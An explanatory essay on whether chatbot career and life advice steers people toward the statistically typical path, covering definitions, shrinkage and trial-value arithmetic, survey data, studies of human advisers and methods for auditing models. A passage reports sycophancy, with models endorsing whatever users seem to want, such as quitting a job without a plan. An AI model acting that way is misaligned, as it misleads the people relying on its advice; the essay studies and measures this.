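# Does AI life and career advice push people toward the statistically typical path?

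## The question and the words needed to ask it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and China's Doubao. People use them for writing and coding, and also for advice about their own lives, such as what to study, which job to take, or whether to leave a safe job for an uncertain one. One model may advise millions of people, more than any careers office ever has, so it matters whether its advice pushes them toward the path in life or work that is already most common among people like them.

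Suppose a 45-year-old nurse wants to leave the ward and train as an instrument maker. She tells a chatbot that she has built two violins at evening classes and has a mortgage and some savings, and asks whether she should go ahead. The answer could fail her in four ways.

It could point her to what most nurses her age do, which is presumably to keep nursing, perhaps in a calmer post. The typical path is what people in a stated comparison group most often do, so it depends on which group is chosen. Among all 45-year-old nurses it is to stay in nursing, but among those who have already built two violins and looked up the price of a course, it may well be to leave.

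Or the model could give her the same few suggestions it gives everyone who is restless at work, such as teaching, coaching and project management. Concentration is the extent to which a model's recommendations go to a few options, whether or not many people in the population take them.

The AI could also talk her out of the plan because the plan is risky. Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a riskier one with a higher average payoff. The payoff need not be money. If she would be much happier at a workbench, counting only her salary gives the wrong payoff.

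The last failure, homogenisation, is a fall in the variety of choices across a population, so it can't be seen in one answer to one nurse and might not hurt her at all. It may happen when thousands of people ask the same model similar questions and do as it suggests.

These four complaints are distinct, though people tend to treat them as one. Imagine a model that recommended occupations in exact proportion to the number of people who hold them. Its most frequent answers would be the most common jobs, yet its recommendations as a whole would be as varied as the workforce. A model that recommended life coaching to every unhappy professional would be extremely narrow but not typical, since few people are life coaches. Cautious advice can also be atypical. Most graduates of a drama school go to auditions, so the typical path for them is risky, and a model that urged them all to become accountants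 would be recommending a cautious but unusual one. Similarly, a suggestion that the nurse cut her hours to three days a week and build violins on the other two would be cautious, even though hardly any nurse does this.

Narrow advice leads to homogenisation only if people follow it and would otherwise have made more varied choices. In a town where nearly every school-leaver takes a job at the same plant, even a model that suggests only five jobs could add variety.

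All of this depends on the baseline we compare the advice with, which could be at least three things: what people do, what human advisers say, or what would serve the person best. "Stay in nursing" is typical of what nurses do, but it may be bolder or more timid than what the nurse's sister or a careers officer would tell her, and it may also be the best advice for her. An adviser who knows little about someone has a good statistical reason to lean toward the group average (this is called shrinkage), so a typical answer isn't necessarily a bad one.

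### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models write out some reasoning or search the web before they answer, but they also produce that reasoning token by token.

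The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. Given the nurse's question, a base model might continue with a stranger's reply from a web forum, or with a second question from a different nurse. It learns about careers from what people write about them, so a path that is common in text may be rare in life, and vice versa. For example, a nurse who became a violin maker has probably written more about the change than a nurse who stayed in nursing has written about staying.

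Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect ratings of its answers, from people or other models, and adjust it to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes one such exercise, which aimed to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to want. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic's researchers built artificial relationship scenarios based on how real users push back, and had Claude answer each one twice. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well each answer fitted Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic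 as Opus 4.6 about relationships, and less sycophantic on other subjects too. The researchers caution that many things change between versions, so the new training data may not account for all of the improvement.

One of their examples of sycophancy, close to the nurse's case, is a model telling a user that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". A grader that marks such an answer down probably helps the user. But somebody has to decide how to distinguish hasty agreement from fair encouragement, and the nurse's chance of getting a yes depends on that decision. Sycophancy also has no fixed direction, since a sycophantic model would support the nurse's plan if she seemed keen and her doubts if she seemed frightened.

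The same question can also get different answers on different days, because the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Developers control how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating each career as a single token, that a model gives 60% to nurse educator, 30% to school nurse and 10% to instrument maker. Those are the odds of each answer at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares them, and after rescaling they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The model still ranks the three careers in the same order, but instrument maker now comes up about twice in a hundred tries instead of ten times. Concentration can therefore come from the temperature setting as well as from what the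 model learned. One answer to one question is weak evidence about either, so careful measurement requires asking many times.

The model bases its answer on its training and the text it is given: the user's message, the developer's instructions and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations. If the nurse doesn't mention the violins, she gets an answer for a 45-year-old nurse. Personalisation means giving the model information about the user so that its answer depends on that information. One has to test whether the answer actually changes and whether the change improves it.

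### How many people ask

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults polled by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Requests for career advice are harder to count than overall use, because most surveys combine all kinds of advice.

Anthropic's study comes closest to a direct count. Its researchers took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 26% concerned work and careers, just behind health at 27% and far ahead of relationships at 12%. That is about 9,800 career conversations, or one in 65 of the 639,000. The share is small, but Claude's total traffic is very large. Anthropic notes that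 Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

The center's companion study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Within that group, 39% had used it for decisions about career or education, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that about one US adult in ten has used AI for such decisions. The true share could well be higher, since someone who asks a chatbot only about job offers may not have been counted in the 27%.

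Young people are more likely to ask AI for advice. Gallup surveyed over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had done so, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The study was about friendship and loneliness, so the 68% includes advice on any topic. Almost 40% of the young Brazilians used AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain.

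The most detailed figures on education come from EAB, which sells recruitment and marketing services to colleges, including one to make them more visible in AI search. It therefore benefits if colleges believe that chatbots now steer applicants. For *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026), EAB surveyed 5,095 US high-school students in October and November 2025. It found that 46% used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% that spring. Among students who had used AI for any purpose, 36% had asked it for advice. That is about half of Gallup's figure, which suggests how much the results depend on the wording and the sample. EAB's respondents were 72% female and 63% in their final year of school, so the results represent students applying to college better than they represent American teenagers as a whole.

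Some of those students wanted a recommendation. Of those who used AI in their college search, 62% had used it to find schools that suited them. One asked which colleges to apply to "based on what you know about me", and another asked for a personality quiz to learn what line of work would suit them best. About a third of students said AI had led them to a school they had not considered before, and 18% had dropped a school from their list because of what AI showed them. Only 7% counted AI among their one or two most trusted sources, so many were evidently acting on advice they did not much trust. EAB, which has the same commercial interest here, has since surveyed more than 2,500 parents. *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026) reports that 57% had used AI to evaluate colleges for their children.

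A quarter of the students in EAB's survey had stopped considering some major because of "advances in AI technology". Those students were reacting to what AI might do to the job market, whether or not a chatbot had advised them, so *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) misreads the figure when it attributes the change to their chatbot research. Madeleine Rhyneer, a vice president at EAB, told Prothero that she could imagine a student with little support from adults giving up on college because a chatbot named becoming an influencer as the quickest way to make money. That advice would be neither typical nor cautious, so informed people disagree about which way AI advice pushes people. Rhyneer also observed that school counsellors often have hundreds of students each. For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a few minutes with a stranger,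 or nobody. Anthropic likewise found people telling Claude that they had come because they could not afford a professional.

China has gone furthest in making this kind of advice a product. Its university entrance exam, the gaokao, had 12.9 million candidates in 2026, who then had to choose among thousands of degree programmes at hundreds of universities. Caixin reported in *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had all released AI agents to help candidates apply. Alibaba's, the Qwen Gaokao Application Expert, appeared on June 10. A few companies could reach a huge audience with such advice. TechNode (2026), citing the research firm QuestMobile, reported that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million.

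*How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) reports that millions of families had turned to chatbots for help with the choice by July. One of the parents was Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not pay for the consultants that middle-class families hire. Zhang rated the chatbots below a human consultant but still found them very helpful. "Before, we only knew about universities near home," he said. Now the family could see where in the country his son's score would get him a place, perhaps even in Shenzhen, where the boy had dreamed of studying.

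The advice gave the Zhangs more choice, but it could still narrow the range of universities chosen across a whole country. Suppose that ten towns each used to send their school-leavers to the local university because it was the only one they knew, and that all ten now consult a chatbot that lists the same five universities for a given score. Among students with the same score, each family's list grows from one university to five, but the number of universities chosen across the ten towns falls from ten to at most five. Zhang's son still gains from the longer list, unless so many others with his score get the same list that the cut-off for Shenzhen rises above his score.

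## When the usual path is the right advice

An adviser who steers people toward the average may be lazy or may be making the best of poor information. Telling which requires knowing how much to trust limited information about a person, and how valuable it is to try something that can be reversed. Simple arithmetic can help a lot with both questions.

### How much to trust thin evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse who wants to build violins has a true fit for the trade between 0 and 100, which nobody knows yet. Among nurses considering such a change, fit averages 50 with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 100, so they typically lie about 10 points from 50. Her evening-class teacher looks at the two violins and puts her at 80. The teacher's guesses are unbiased but rough, with an error variance of 300, so they typically miss by about 17 points.

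A sensible estimate lies somewhere between 50 and 80:

estimate = group mean + *w* × (individual evidence − group mean)

A weight *w* of 0 ignores the teacher, and a weight of 1 takes the teacher's word for it. In between, the estimate leaves out a share (1 − *w*) of whatever really sets the nurse apart from the group, and lets in a share *w* of the teacher's error. If the error has nothing to do with her true fit, the average squared miss is

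(1 − *w*)² × group variance + *w*² × error variance

which is smallest when

*w* = group variance / (group variance + error variance)

Here *w* is 100/400, or 0.25, and the estimate is 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 57.5. Believing the teacher outright would give an average squared miss of 300, and ignoring the teacher would give 100. The best weight gives 75, which is the case for shrinkage. An adviser who simply believed the teacher would do worse than one who treated this nurse as average. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) uses an equivalent formula to model how students learn which subject suits them.

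Now suppose nine people judge her work independently, each with the same error variance as the teacher, and their scores also average 80. The error variance of the average is 300/9, about 33, so *w* rises to 0.75 and the estimate to 72.5. With nine scores instead of one, the evidence now counts for more than the group average.

Shrinkage also affects how often an adviser recommends anything unusual. Suppose violin-making beats nursing only for people whose true fit is above 65. If fit follows a bell curve, 67 of every 1,000 nurses in this group meet that threshold. The last column of the table shows how many of the 1,000 would get an estimate above 65 from an adviser who weighs the evidence perfectly.

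| Independent pieces of evidence | Weight *w* | Estimate if the evidence averages 80 | Nurses per 1,000 with an estimate above 65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 57.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 65 | 17 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 72.5 | 42 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 77 | 57 |

When the adviser has only one piece of evidence about each person, it tells almost everyone to stay in nursing, including nearly all of the 67 who should leave. None of these answers is a mistake, given what the adviser knows. So if a model gives nearly everyone the usual advice after a one-line question, that doesn't by itself show that the model is at fault.

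Advice goes wrong when it doesn't change as evidence accumulates. If the adviser keeps the weight at 0.25 after hearing from nine judges, the average squared error is about 58, when it could have been 25.

A chatbot does have some reason to adjust its estimate slowly, though. The calculation with nine judges assumed that their errors were independent. If all nine share half of the error variance, perhaps because they are friends of the same kindly teacher, the estimate rises only to about 61. A chatbot usually hears everything from one person, who may be in love with the plan or frightened of it, so nine encouraging facts in one message are worth less than nine independent opinions.

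The formula pulls the estimate toward the group's average *fit*, so it doesn't justify assuming that what most of the group *does* will suit someone. If people generally choose well, the most common choice is a fair guide to what suits them. But if many nurses stay because they are afraid to leave, the fact that most nurses stay partly reflects that fear, and an adviser who relies on it may advise a nurse to stay in a job that doesn't suit them.

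### What a trial is worth

So far we have assumed that the nurse's choice is permanent. Often she could try the new trade for a while and return to nursing if it doesn't work out, and that changes the answer a great deal.

Take a ten-year horizon and count in thousands. The safe job pays 60 a year. The risky one pays 30 in the first year, after which it becomes clear whether she has succeeded. With probability 0.1 she has, and earns 150 a year from then on. Otherwise she goes on earning 30 for as long as she stays. Her average earnings over the ten years are:

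- staying in the safe job: 10 × 60 = 600
- committing to the risky job: 30 + 9 × (0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 30) = 408
- trying it for a year, then going back if it fails: 30 + 9 × (0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 60) = 651

Success is equally unlikely in the last two cases. The trial is still worth taking because failure costs her only 30, the pay she gives up in the first year, while success brings an extra 90 a year for nine years, or 810. It therefore breaks even at a success probability of 30/810, or about 0.037, whereas committing for good needs about 0.28. An adviser who considers only whether success is likely will advise against both, which is the wrong advice about the trial.

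The result depends heavily on whether she can return to her old job and at what pay. If failing to get it back would leave her stuck earning 30, the trial is worthwhile only if her chance of returning is above roughly 79%. If she is sure to get back but at lower pay, a cut of more than about 10% eliminates the gain. So whether the hospital grants unpaid leave could matter more than how good her violins are. The result also depends on how quickly she learns whether she can make it. If that takes three years earning 30, the trial is worth 573 and she should stay in her job.

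An unusual path can be worth trying even when the shrunken estimate of fit is too low to justify committing to it. After the teacher's verdict alone, the best estimate of the nurse's fit was 57.5, below the 65 she would need. But that estimate is very uncertain, and there is about a 19% chance that her true fit is above 65. If success in the income example requires a fit above 65, that chance is too low to justify committing but about five times what would justify a trial. Thin evidence is a reason not to bet everything on an unusual path, and often a reason to get better evidence. Good advice to her would be to spend a year at the workbench, which is atypical, without resigning for good, which is typical. An audit that scored only whether the model said "stay" or "go" would miss that combination.

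Even a good trial usually fails. Nine times out of ten, the nurse would return to the ward with 570 instead of 600, and might reasonably feel badly advised. An adviser whose users rated each answer by its outcome would learn to stop suggesting trials.

### Do people change too little?

If people already make every change worth making, typical advice does little harm. Whether they do is hard to study, since nobody can order a random half of a sample to quit their jobs. For *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), the economist Steven Levitt came close by setting up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant "make the change" and tails "leave things as they are". The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, starting in January 2013. Among the important questions, the most common was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses. Levitt surveyed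 the participants two months and six months later, along with a friend or relative if they had named one.

After six months, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who hadn't. That comparison proves little, because the people who changed may have differed in other ways. The coin toss avoids this problem because only luck determined who got heads. On important questions, heads made a change 11 percentage points more likely. It also left people slightly happier at six months, by what works out to about a quarter of a point. If the coin affected happiness only by getting some people to change, that difference must come entirely from the 11% whose decision it swung. Dividing the difference by 11% gives an average gain of 2.15 points for those people, with a standard error of 0.65. Two months after the toss, the estimate was only 0.55,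 too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Undecided people should do about equally well either way, if they have judged their situation correctly. These people did much better when they made a change, which suggests they had been too cautious. In the journal version of the paper, Levitt (2021) adds that people whose coin toss came up for change were also more satisfied with their decisions.

The sample limits how far this result generalizes. Participants were mostly followers of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and tended to be young, male and well educated. They were also willing to consult a coin toss about decisions as serious as their marriage. Levitt recruited undecided people on purpose, so the result isn't evidence about those who are content where they are. Chatbot users who ask "should I quit?" may well resemble the undecided participants more than they resemble the average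 worker, but nobody has shown that.

Many participants also never answered the surveys. Levitt got 13,935 responses at two months and 8,159 at six. The friends' reports showed what some of the people who didn't reply had done. People who had followed the coin were more likely to reply (86% against 80% at two months), which may account for a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on behaviour. Levitt found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, which would have been a more serious bias.

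Participants reported their own happiness, and someone who has just left a partner or a career has reasons to insist that it was for the best. Participants' friends reported about the same gap in happiness between people who made a change and people who didn't. But there were too few friends to repeat the coin-based estimate, so their reports check only the weaker comparison between changers and non-changers.

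The results for single questions are much less certain than the average. The estimated effect of quitting a job was +5.2 points on a ten-point scale, which is too large to take literally, with a standard error of 2.3. The estimate for going back to school was zero, give or take 1.3, and for starting a business it was +5.3, give or take 5.7. Levitt left out questions such as "What should I major in?" because they have no status quo to compare with, so we can't tell from the study whether students choose their subjects too cautiously. Levitt calls the results "merely suggestive", which seems right, but they do make it unsafe to assume that people are wise to hesitate.

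### What happens to people who try

Starting a business is the standard example of a bad bet. Earlier studies concluded that entrepreneurs earn less than similar employees and bear more risk. Manso (2016) argues in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that their estimates are biased because they leave out the value of being able to experiment and stop.

The nurse's example shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 people like her start a trial every year, and all who fail go back after twelve months. Anyone who surveys the risky trade at a given moment will find 100 beginners earning 30 and 90 survivors from earlier years earning 150. The typical person in the trade earns half the safe wage. Yet the people who tried it average 651 over ten years, against 600 for those who never did. The survey excludes the earnings of everyone who went back, so an adviser who quoted its typical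 income would be accurate but misleading.

Manso followed people over time and found returns to entrepreneurship more attractive than earlier research had suggested. According to Entrepreneur magazine's account of the study, 52% of ventures lasted less than two years. Entrepreneurs who went back to a salaried job earned about as much over their lifetimes as people who had never left, and those who stayed in business earned more. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, found that people often move between paid work and self-employment, which is consistent with trying self-employment to learn what they can earn. The option to return to paid work raises the expected lifetime value of self-employment above what a single year's pay would suggest.

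This evidence is about people who chose to start a business, and presumably many of them knew they could get a job again. Someone who would find that harder might not do as well.

Malamud studied a related question in education, whether it is better to choose a field early and get good at it or to sample several first. Students in England applied to university to study one subject, while those in Scotland took several for two years before settling on one. Malamud compared how often 1980 graduates from the two countries went into work unrelated to their degree. If university mainly teaches skills, English graduates should switch less, because they have more specialised skill to lose. If it mainly helps students find out what suits them, English graduates should switch more, because they chose before they knew.

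After adjusting for students who cross the border to study, Malamud estimates that Scottish graduates were about 6 percentage points less likely than English graduates to end up in an unrelated field. The Scottish switching rate was around 42%. To check whether the timing of the choice was the cause, Malamud looked at Wales, where students also specialise early, and found no difference from England. There was also no difference between English and Scottish postgraduates, who specialise at the same point in both countries. The gap among first-degree graduates was still there six years after graduation.

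So a fair number of English students had chosen a subject with little evidence that it suited them, then switched to unrelated occupations once they knew more, even though this meant giving up skills they had spent three years acquiring. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2007) found that graduates who switched earned less at first but caught up within several years. The advantage of the Scottish system faded in the same way. For a 17-year-old who asks a chatbot what to study, this favours a course that leaves room to change over one confidently matched to a personality quiz. It also suggests that a wrong first choice usually does less harm than people fear, at least for those who graduated in Britain in 1980.

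### The case for caution

Much of what people hear about bold career changes comes from those who succeeded. In the nurse's example, 10 of every 100 people who try the risky trade succeed. If each success is ten times as likely as a failure to end up in an interview or a blog post, then successes make up 100 of every 190 stories, about 53%. Anyone who took 53% as the odds of success would conclude that even committing for good was worthwhile, when the real odds of 10% are far too low to justify it. An adviser that learned about careers from such stories ought to discount them heavily, and its caution might then seem timid to a reader of the same stories.

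It is also impossible to tell reliably in advance which attempts will be the exceptions. Even professional investors can't, according to *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf. Most venture capital investments lose money, but investors can rely on a rare enormous success because they hold many investments at once. The nurse has only one career, so a good average result across a hundred people like her is little comfort if she is one of the ninety who do badly.

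Averaging income also treats every unit of money as equally valuable, but an extra unit matters more to someone who is short of money. Suppose instead that doubling the nurse's income does her the same amount of good whatever her starting income, and that she has no savings to draw on in the lean year. The break-even probability for the trial then rises from 3.7% to about 8.4%, so a trial with a 10% chance of success is still worthwhile, but only just. And if her mortgage and food cost 40 a year, she can't live on 30, whatever the odds of success. Telling her to keep her job would then be good advice, though the same advice would be poor for a colleague with a working spouse and a paid-off flat.

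Levitt's data offer weak evidence of this. Among participants with incomes above $50,000, the estimated gain from an important change was 3.1 points at six months. Among those below $50,000, it was 0.6 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. The estimates are too rough to show that the two groups differ, but the direction fits the idea that change goes better for people with a financial cushion. An adviser who knows only that people who make changes tend to be happier, and tells everyone so, could do the most harm to those with the least to fall back on.

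The cautious answer is therefore sometimes right for a reason specific to the person, and then the adviser should be able to name that reason. If the adviser says "You would have four months of savings and no right to return", she can check whether that is true and perhaps do something about it, whereas "Most people find this risky" doesn't tell her what to check or change in her own situation. Later sections report measurements of whether language models are more cautious than such reasons justify.

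### What human advisers do

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot for career advice may ask a parent, so it matters whether parents favor the typical path. Swiss teenagers say every year that their parents influence their choice of career more than anyone else does. About two thirds of them go into vocational training, mostly apprenticeships, at an age when a parent has to sign the contract. In *Are Parents an Obstacle to Gender-Atypical Occupational Choices?*, Wolter and Zöllner (2024) asked 5,940 Swiss adults to imagine a son or a daughter with two apprenticeship offers, one in an occupation dominated by men and one in an occupation dominated by women. The occupations made similar intellectual demands, and the child was equally interested in both. The researchers assigned the child's sex at random and didn't mention which occupation was dominated by men and which by women.

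Adults recommended the male-dominated occupation to sons 60.3% of the time and to daughters 51.3% of the time. So they nudged sons toward the typical path for their sex and were close to neutral with daughters. People with and without children gave almost the same answers. The scenario was hypothetical, and real parents' knowledge of their child could weaken or strengthen the bias.

Apprenticeships in Switzerland remain strongly divided by sex, so an even split in the advice to daughters is less typical than what young women there do. But the same adults advise sons differently, so they still treat the two sexes unequally. A chatbot that recommended male-dominated trades to 60% of boys and 51% of girls would be biased by the standard of equal treatment, but no worse than a Swiss adult, and its advice would be less divided by sex than the labour market.

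Young people may also feel some pull toward the usual path before any adviser, human or AI, has said anything. Brenøe and Rutnam (2026), in *Parents' Perceptions of Occupational Fit*, found that parents do give gendered recommendations, but that students considerably overestimate how much fathers want boys in male-dominated occupations and mothers want girls in female-dominated ones. Just thinking about the parent of their own sex made students aspire more to occupations typical of that sex.

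Research does not show that people generally take more or less risk with someone else's life than with their own. Polman and Wu (2020) pooled the many conflicting studies in *Decision making for others involving risk*. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that their average difference between choices for others and choices for oneself was only 0.10 standard deviations. In hypothetical high-stakes scenarios, the differences ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 in the opposite direction.

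*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 78 results from 7,576 participants and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. But people were more cautious for others in medical decisions and bolder for others in decisions about personal relationships. Another meta-analysis, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), found that people were more cautious for others when there was something to lose (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), but not when only gains were at stake. A career change usually puts something at risk, so this suggests some extra caution from human advisers, but none of these averages is specifically about careers.

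*I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) tested one explanation for the mixed results, that people choose for others whatever their society admires in that situation. They would then take more risks for others than for themselves where daring is admired, and fewer where safety is admired. If so, an uncle whose society admires daring in romance and safety in careers might urge his nephew to ask a girl out but to stay in the civil service.

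Most of these experiments use students, and professional advisers might behave differently. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals, including financial advisers at a trade union and managers at a hospital. They chose between a safe and a risky option in matters such as pensions and layoffs, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Mayiwar found no consistent difference between the risks they took for themselves and for others. But in all four experiments, they took more risk when the same outcomes were described as losses rather than gains. A chatbot whose advice changed with the phrasing would therefore share a weakness with the professionals it might replace.

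One experiment comes close to showing human advisers using shrinkage. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, people made choices whose outcomes affected real recipients. When they chose for a stranger, cautious people took more risk than they would have for themselves, and bold people took less, so both moved toward the middle. When they chose for a friend, this shift disappeared. People would behave this way if they fell back on the average for strangers but not for friends. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether participants had put themselves in the stranger's place or only set aside some of their own taste for risk.

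## How to measure a pull toward the usual path

Parents and careers officers also favour some paths over others, so a language model's bias should be judged against theirs, in both strength and direction. An audit does this by asking the model the same kind of question many times, recording its recommendations and comparing them with a baseline. It can't show whether people's choices become more alike (homogenisation), because that requires data on what they did after getting the advice.

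### Choosing a baseline and writing the questions

Suppose that of the nurses who leave ward work in their forties, 40% move to a clinic, 30% train other nurses, 20% go into administration and 10% leave health care (the figures are invented). These shares are a baseline for what people do, and the auditor must state which group they describe.

Official job statistics are the easiest baseline to get, but they are often the wrong one, because they count who holds which job, while someone asking for advice wants to know where to go next. *STEP* (Johary et al., 2026) used recorded careers to test software that recommends a person's next job. One of its measures is the distance between the person's last occupation and each recommended one in ESCO, the European classification of occupations. It compared this with the distance of the moves people actually made. The comparison could reveal a pull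 toward staying close to one's present job, which a count of popular jobs would miss.

Other baselines are closer to what would serve the person. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) scores the universities that models recommend on criteria that include reputation and whether the student could realistically attend. An audit can also track a single kind of option, as *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does with AI-related fields.

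The test questions need to include personal facts, because the usual path is often the right answer to a one-line question. In a good test, the AI gets several versions of the same question, with the two violins added first, then the savings, then the right to return to the ward, to see whether its advice changes. Whoever grades the answers needs the same facts. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) investigates how much safety scores change when the grader knows the user's circumstances.

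Most audits send their questions through an API, which lets software query the model directly. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which concerns health questions, points out that the consumer chatbot is a different system, with its own instructions and memories of earlier chats. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that identical prompts can get different answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions. An API audit therefore measures how the model answers a user with no earlier chats, and a nurse who has been discussing varnish with her chatbot for months may get different advice.

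### Sampling and coding the answers

Each repeat of a question needs a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the question lists options, their order should vary, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so the model gives practically the same answer every time. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the auditor can't distinguish a model that puts a 51% probability on the clinic from one that puts 99% on it.

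Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, show how much the decoding setting affects the variety of a model's output. They gave OLMo, a small open model, 20,000 short openings from its own training text and counted the occupations it named in its continuations. The original text had as much variety as 49.9 equally common occupations. The equivalent figure for the model's continuations was 44.7 with ordinary random sampling and 35.9 with greedy decoding, so more than 60% of the narrowing under greedy decoding came from the setting. The study didn't test advice, but anyone who audits advice runs the same risk of blaming the model for narrowing that the setting caused.

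Auditors can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 through the API when the model reasons before answering, according to *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An audit of those models can still measure the variety that users get, but it can't easily separate the model's learned preferences from the developer's settings.

The next step is to turn each answer into data. When there are thousands of long answers, researchers usually use another language model to do this. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) used two models to score how strongly each answer backed one side of a question, from −4 to +4. The scoring models saw the two sides in random order and weren't shown which model had written the answer. Their scores were within one point of each other 97.7% of the time.

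Judges agree much less on which answer is better than on which has more of a given trait. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 19 automated judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts, but all 19 found the same answer more specific. Across the whole dataset, when two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which one had more of a given trait. They agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, so some traits are hard to judge even on their own. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused a task, but so little on quality that the researchers dropped that measure.

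An audit of career advice should therefore record what the model recommended, not whether the advice was good. For the nurse, the codes might be "stay", "leave", "try it for a year with a way back" and "no recommendation". Under a sensible rule in the coding manual of *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), human coders must not mark advice down merely because they would have recommended something else.

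Overall quality scores may also favour non-committal answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that automated judges gave low scores to answers such as a bare "yes" or "no" in every judging setup tested, though this may be because the answers were one word long rather than because they were committal. Some rubrics do penalise commitment outright. The one in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025), for example, counts non-directive answers as safe. If an audit uses such a score as its standard of good advice, a model that never tells anyone to do anything could rank highest.

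### Computing the measures

Suppose the audit of the nurses' question finds that the model recommends the clinic 70% of the time, teaching 20% and administration 10%, and never recommends leaving health care. We can describe this result with two numbers.

Entropy measures how widely the recommendations spread. If the model recommends path *i* with probability *qᵢ*, then

entropy = −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ*

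in units called bits. An even split between two paths gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, meaning the number of equally common options that would have the same entropy.

Average popularity measures how typical the recommendations are. It weights the share of people who take each path, *pᵢ*, by how often the model recommends it:

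average popularity = Σ *qᵢ* *pᵢ*

For this model it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.36. The table compares this model with three other possible models.

| Clinic / teaching / administration / leaving (%) | Entropy (bits) | Effective options | Average popularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 (matches the population) | 1.85 | 3.6 | 0.30 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 / 0 (the audited model) | 1.16 | 2.2 | 0.36 |
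| 0 / 10 / 20 / 70 (the same shares reversed) | 1.16 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 (always teaching) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

Concentration and typicality need separate measures. The audited model's advice is more concentrated than the population's choices and favors more common paths. The reversed model's advice is equally concentrated but sends most nurses down the rarest path, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two models. Average popularity alone can't distinguish a model that sends every nurse into teaching from one that matches the population, because both score 0.30.

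Both numbers depend on how the auditor groups the options. Merging "administration" and "leaving health care" into one option raises the population's average popularity to 0.34 and the model's to 0.37, which halves the gap. The auditor has to use the same grouping for the people and the model, and it's best to choose it before looking at the answers.

Small samples make a model look narrower than it is, because rare recommendations may not turn up. Wu and Farnia give the standard approximation, in which the measured entropy falls short by about (*s* − 1)/(2*n*) nats for *s* possible options and *n* answers (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a model spread its advice evenly over 100 occupations, 500 answers would on average show only about 90 effective options. A comparison with a labour survey of many thousands of people would then make the model's advice look less varied than people's jobs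 even if the two were equally varied. A small sample also makes average popularity noisier, but doesn't bias it.

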